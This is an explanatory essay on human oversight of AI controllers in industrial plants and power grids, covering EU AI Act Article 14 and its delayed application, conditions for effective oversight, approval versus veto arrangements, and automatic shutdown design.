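People sometimes confuse this with the claim that humans make better ethical judgements than machines. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists that claim among the hopes behind human oversight. It is a claim about performance, so it needs evidence.

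### The oversight rule in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended rule, requires providers (the companies that develop or supply these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the rule does not require a person to approve each action.

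The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar means. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For a cement kiln, a safe state might mean returning to the older controller, since stopping the kiln itself is expensive and can damage it.

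Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about these errors did not help them notice events that their aid missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a grid operator's employer, not the provider of her tool, can decide how many alarms she handles on a night shift.

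None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

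Older systems may be exempt for much longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 fall outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. People may disagree about when a controller's design has changed if its supplier retrains it every month.

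### Kilns mostly outside, grids partly inside

Annex III's infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list cement or chemical plants. According to McCann FitzGerald, even a system at a power company falls in the category only if it is a *safety component* and the company has been officially designated as a critical entity.

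The 2026 regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI that a plant uses only for performance optimisation, automation or convenience, with no safety role. A kiln optimiser that saves fuel within limits enforced by a separate safety system is therefore probably not high-risk. The regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect the Act's own, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

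The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows how hard it is to decide which power-grid software is high-risk. A program that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A supplier could describe the same software either way. GridOptions, which offers TenneT's operators plans to relieve overloaded lines, could plausibly fit either description.

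Another example is a program that warns a control centre of coming outages. The European Commission leaves it out because it is only one precaution among several, and because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for what happens when the program gives no warning. In Skitka's study, students whose aid failed to prompt them missed far more events than students who had no aid. A grid can run without such a program, but operators used to it may be worse at spotting the outages it misses.

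The examples are also in some tension with the general guidance. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Yet several of the excluded grid tools seem harmless largely because an operator, rather than the tool, controls the switches. The guidance may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

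### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

A rule that requires oversight may do harm if people cannot provide it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed about 40 such policies and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that they cannot. Green also argues that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful program, justify it by pointing to the official who is free to override it, and blame that official when the program goes wrong.

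Green was writing about government, where a program might assess defendants or benefit claims. The first part of the criticism applies less to a kiln operator, who gets better feedback than a judge. Sterz and colleagues also point to studies in which operators caught mistakes by automated systems. The second part applies equally to industry. A supplier whose optimiser fails during start-up can call it safe because an operator is watching, and the buyer may then put off fixing it.

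Green would require institutions to show that people can oversee a decision aid before anyone relies on their oversight. If a plant's operators miss most of the wrong recommendations in a simulator test, the plant should not count their supervision as a safeguard.

Sterz and colleagues ask what an overseer would need in order to succeed, and propose four conditions:

1. *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
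2. *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
3. *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
4. *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer fails the first condition if the stop button does not work or if everyone in the office ignores their objections. The Asiana pilots had causal power but lacked epistemic access. Even a conscientious overseer fails the third condition if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A bonus for agreeing with the aid undermines the fourth.

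According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. An operator in a moral crumple zone typically lacks at least one of them. If they are right, the job design that makes it unfair to blame her also makes her ineffective as a safeguard, so a company cannot defend the arrangement by saying it at least protects the public.

The match between responsibility and effectiveness may be less exact than they suggest. An operator who could have checked a scanner in two minutes and did not is partly responsible for what followed, since blame can depend on what she could have done on a single occasion. But if she skips that check on most nights, she is not an effective safeguard, even if she means well, because effectiveness depends on what she usually does.

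Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead define effectiveness by its result, a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding forms: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that overseer and AI together do better than either alone. A plant that only needs operators to take over when the AI fails does not have to show that they improve everyday decisions. But measuring harm takes a very long time where accidents are rare, so a plant also needs to check Sterz and colleagues' conditions beforehand.

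Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. At a kiln, the operator would correct single settings in real time. An engineer would review weeks of data and might notice that the aid's forecasts had worsened since the plant changed quarries. A compliance officer would check that emissions are legal. This helps accountability, because an operator on one night shift cannot see a slow drift and should not have to answer for it. The layers have to be explicit, though, or the engineer and the operator may each assume that the other is watching.

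### Approval, veto and limits

The plant still has to decide which actions the machine may take before anyone approves them. The main arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The action does not happen | Time to judge every proposal |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead | Time to judge before the deadline |
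| Action within set limits | The controller keeps acting inside them | Limits that cover the real dangers |
| Automatic shutdown she cannot block | The plant shuts down | Reliable sensors and a safe way to stop |

To compare approval with a veto, suppose the operator would decide the same way under both if she responded in time. The arrangements then differ only when she does not respond. Let $a$ be the share of proposals that are right, $C_m$ the cost of failing to carry out a right one, and $C_w$ the cost of carrying out a wrong one. In those cases, approval loses $aC_m$ on average and a veto loses $(1 - a)C_w$. The veto is therefore better if

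$\dfrac{C_w}{C_m} < \dfrac{a}{1 - a}$

If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, requiring approval is better than allowing a veto only when a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. A veto makes sense if the aid proposes closing the inlet of an overflowing tank, because closing it needlessly loses only a few minutes of production. If the aid proposes starting a pump that a mechanic may be repairing, the plant should require approval, even if the aid is right 99 per cent of the time.

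A veto only works if the operator has time to use it. In the formaldehyde experiment, even people with the aid took more than a minute on average to take manual control, so a one-minute limit would have run out before a typical participant acted. Sheridan warns that recovering control can take much longer than designers expect. The log of a veto system is also poor evidence that the operator agreed. It records only that she did not object, and she may have been reading another screen or have left the room. A manager who treats her silence as consent makes her a moral crumple zone, meaning that she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

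Having operators approve each recommendation leaves better records but takes more work, which is partly why Google stopped doing it for data centre cooling. In 2016, its AI company DeepMind reported that a program's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, Google was letting a newer program control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the program read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose among those that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions again, and operators could take back control at any time.

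Google put the savings from direct control at about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after some months, as the program gathered more data. In 2022, DeepMind reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a similar approach at two commercial buildings. These are the developers' own figures, and some buildings have more room for improvement than others.

Google's case was also easier than most because one company owned the building, ran the cooling and built the program, which left little doubt about who would answer for a failure. A cement company that buys its optimiser may set the limits while the supplier trains the model. If the kiln stays within every limit and still makes a month of poor clinker, each can blame the other unless their contract specifies who is responsible for what. Limits also do not settle who should answer for a danger that nobody anticipated.

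### A shutdown that nobody can block

Some dangers develop too fast for a person to approve or veto the response. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe how large plants divide the work in such cases. The designer is responsible for protecting the plant, and does so by building automatic systems that shut it down when certain measurements pass a limit. The operators keep production going within those limits. In principle, this divides responsibility clearly, because the designer and the operators pursue separate goals and hardly need to communicate.

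Rasmussen and Goodstein say that in practice designers are seldom completely confident in their automatic systems, so they tell operators to check that the safety actions happen and to step in if they do not. As with an interlock, operators then need to know the designer's reasons, and the division between them is no longer clear. Rasmussen and Goodstein call the mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions one of the major prediction problems in safety assessment.

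The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 is the best-known example. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators reduced the flow because an instrument suggested that the system had too much water. Part of the core melted. The core would probably have survived if the operators had been unable to reduce the flow. But they had reason to think the valve had closed, because a light on their panel had gone out when the valve received the signal to close, so blaming them alone would make them another moral crumple zone.

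Automatic protection that people cannot easily override can also be fatal. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software meant to make the aircraft safer relied on a single faulty sensor, and the pilots could not keep correcting it. Reactors and aircraft need different arrangements because a reactor can be shut down and kept cool, while an aircraft has to keep flying. The case for a shutdown that nobody can block is strongest when a plant has a safe state to go to, several independent sensors have to agree, and a needless shutdown does far less harm than a missed one.

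Article 14 makes this harder if the protective system itself uses high-risk AI. Overseers must be able to override its output in any particular situation, and a shutdown they cannot block does not allow that. A provider would have to argue that letting them block it is not "appropriate and proportionate". It would be simpler to use AI for optimisation, give the operator a button that turns the AI off, and leave the final shutdown to conventional equipment with fixed limits.

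The operator should still be able to start a shutdown herself, because she may see a danger that the sensors miss. If she does so in good faith and is wrong, the plant should treat the lost production as a cost of the safeguard. If the automatic system shuts the plant down needlessly, the people who designed it and set its limits should answer for the loss, since they gave her no way to prevent it.
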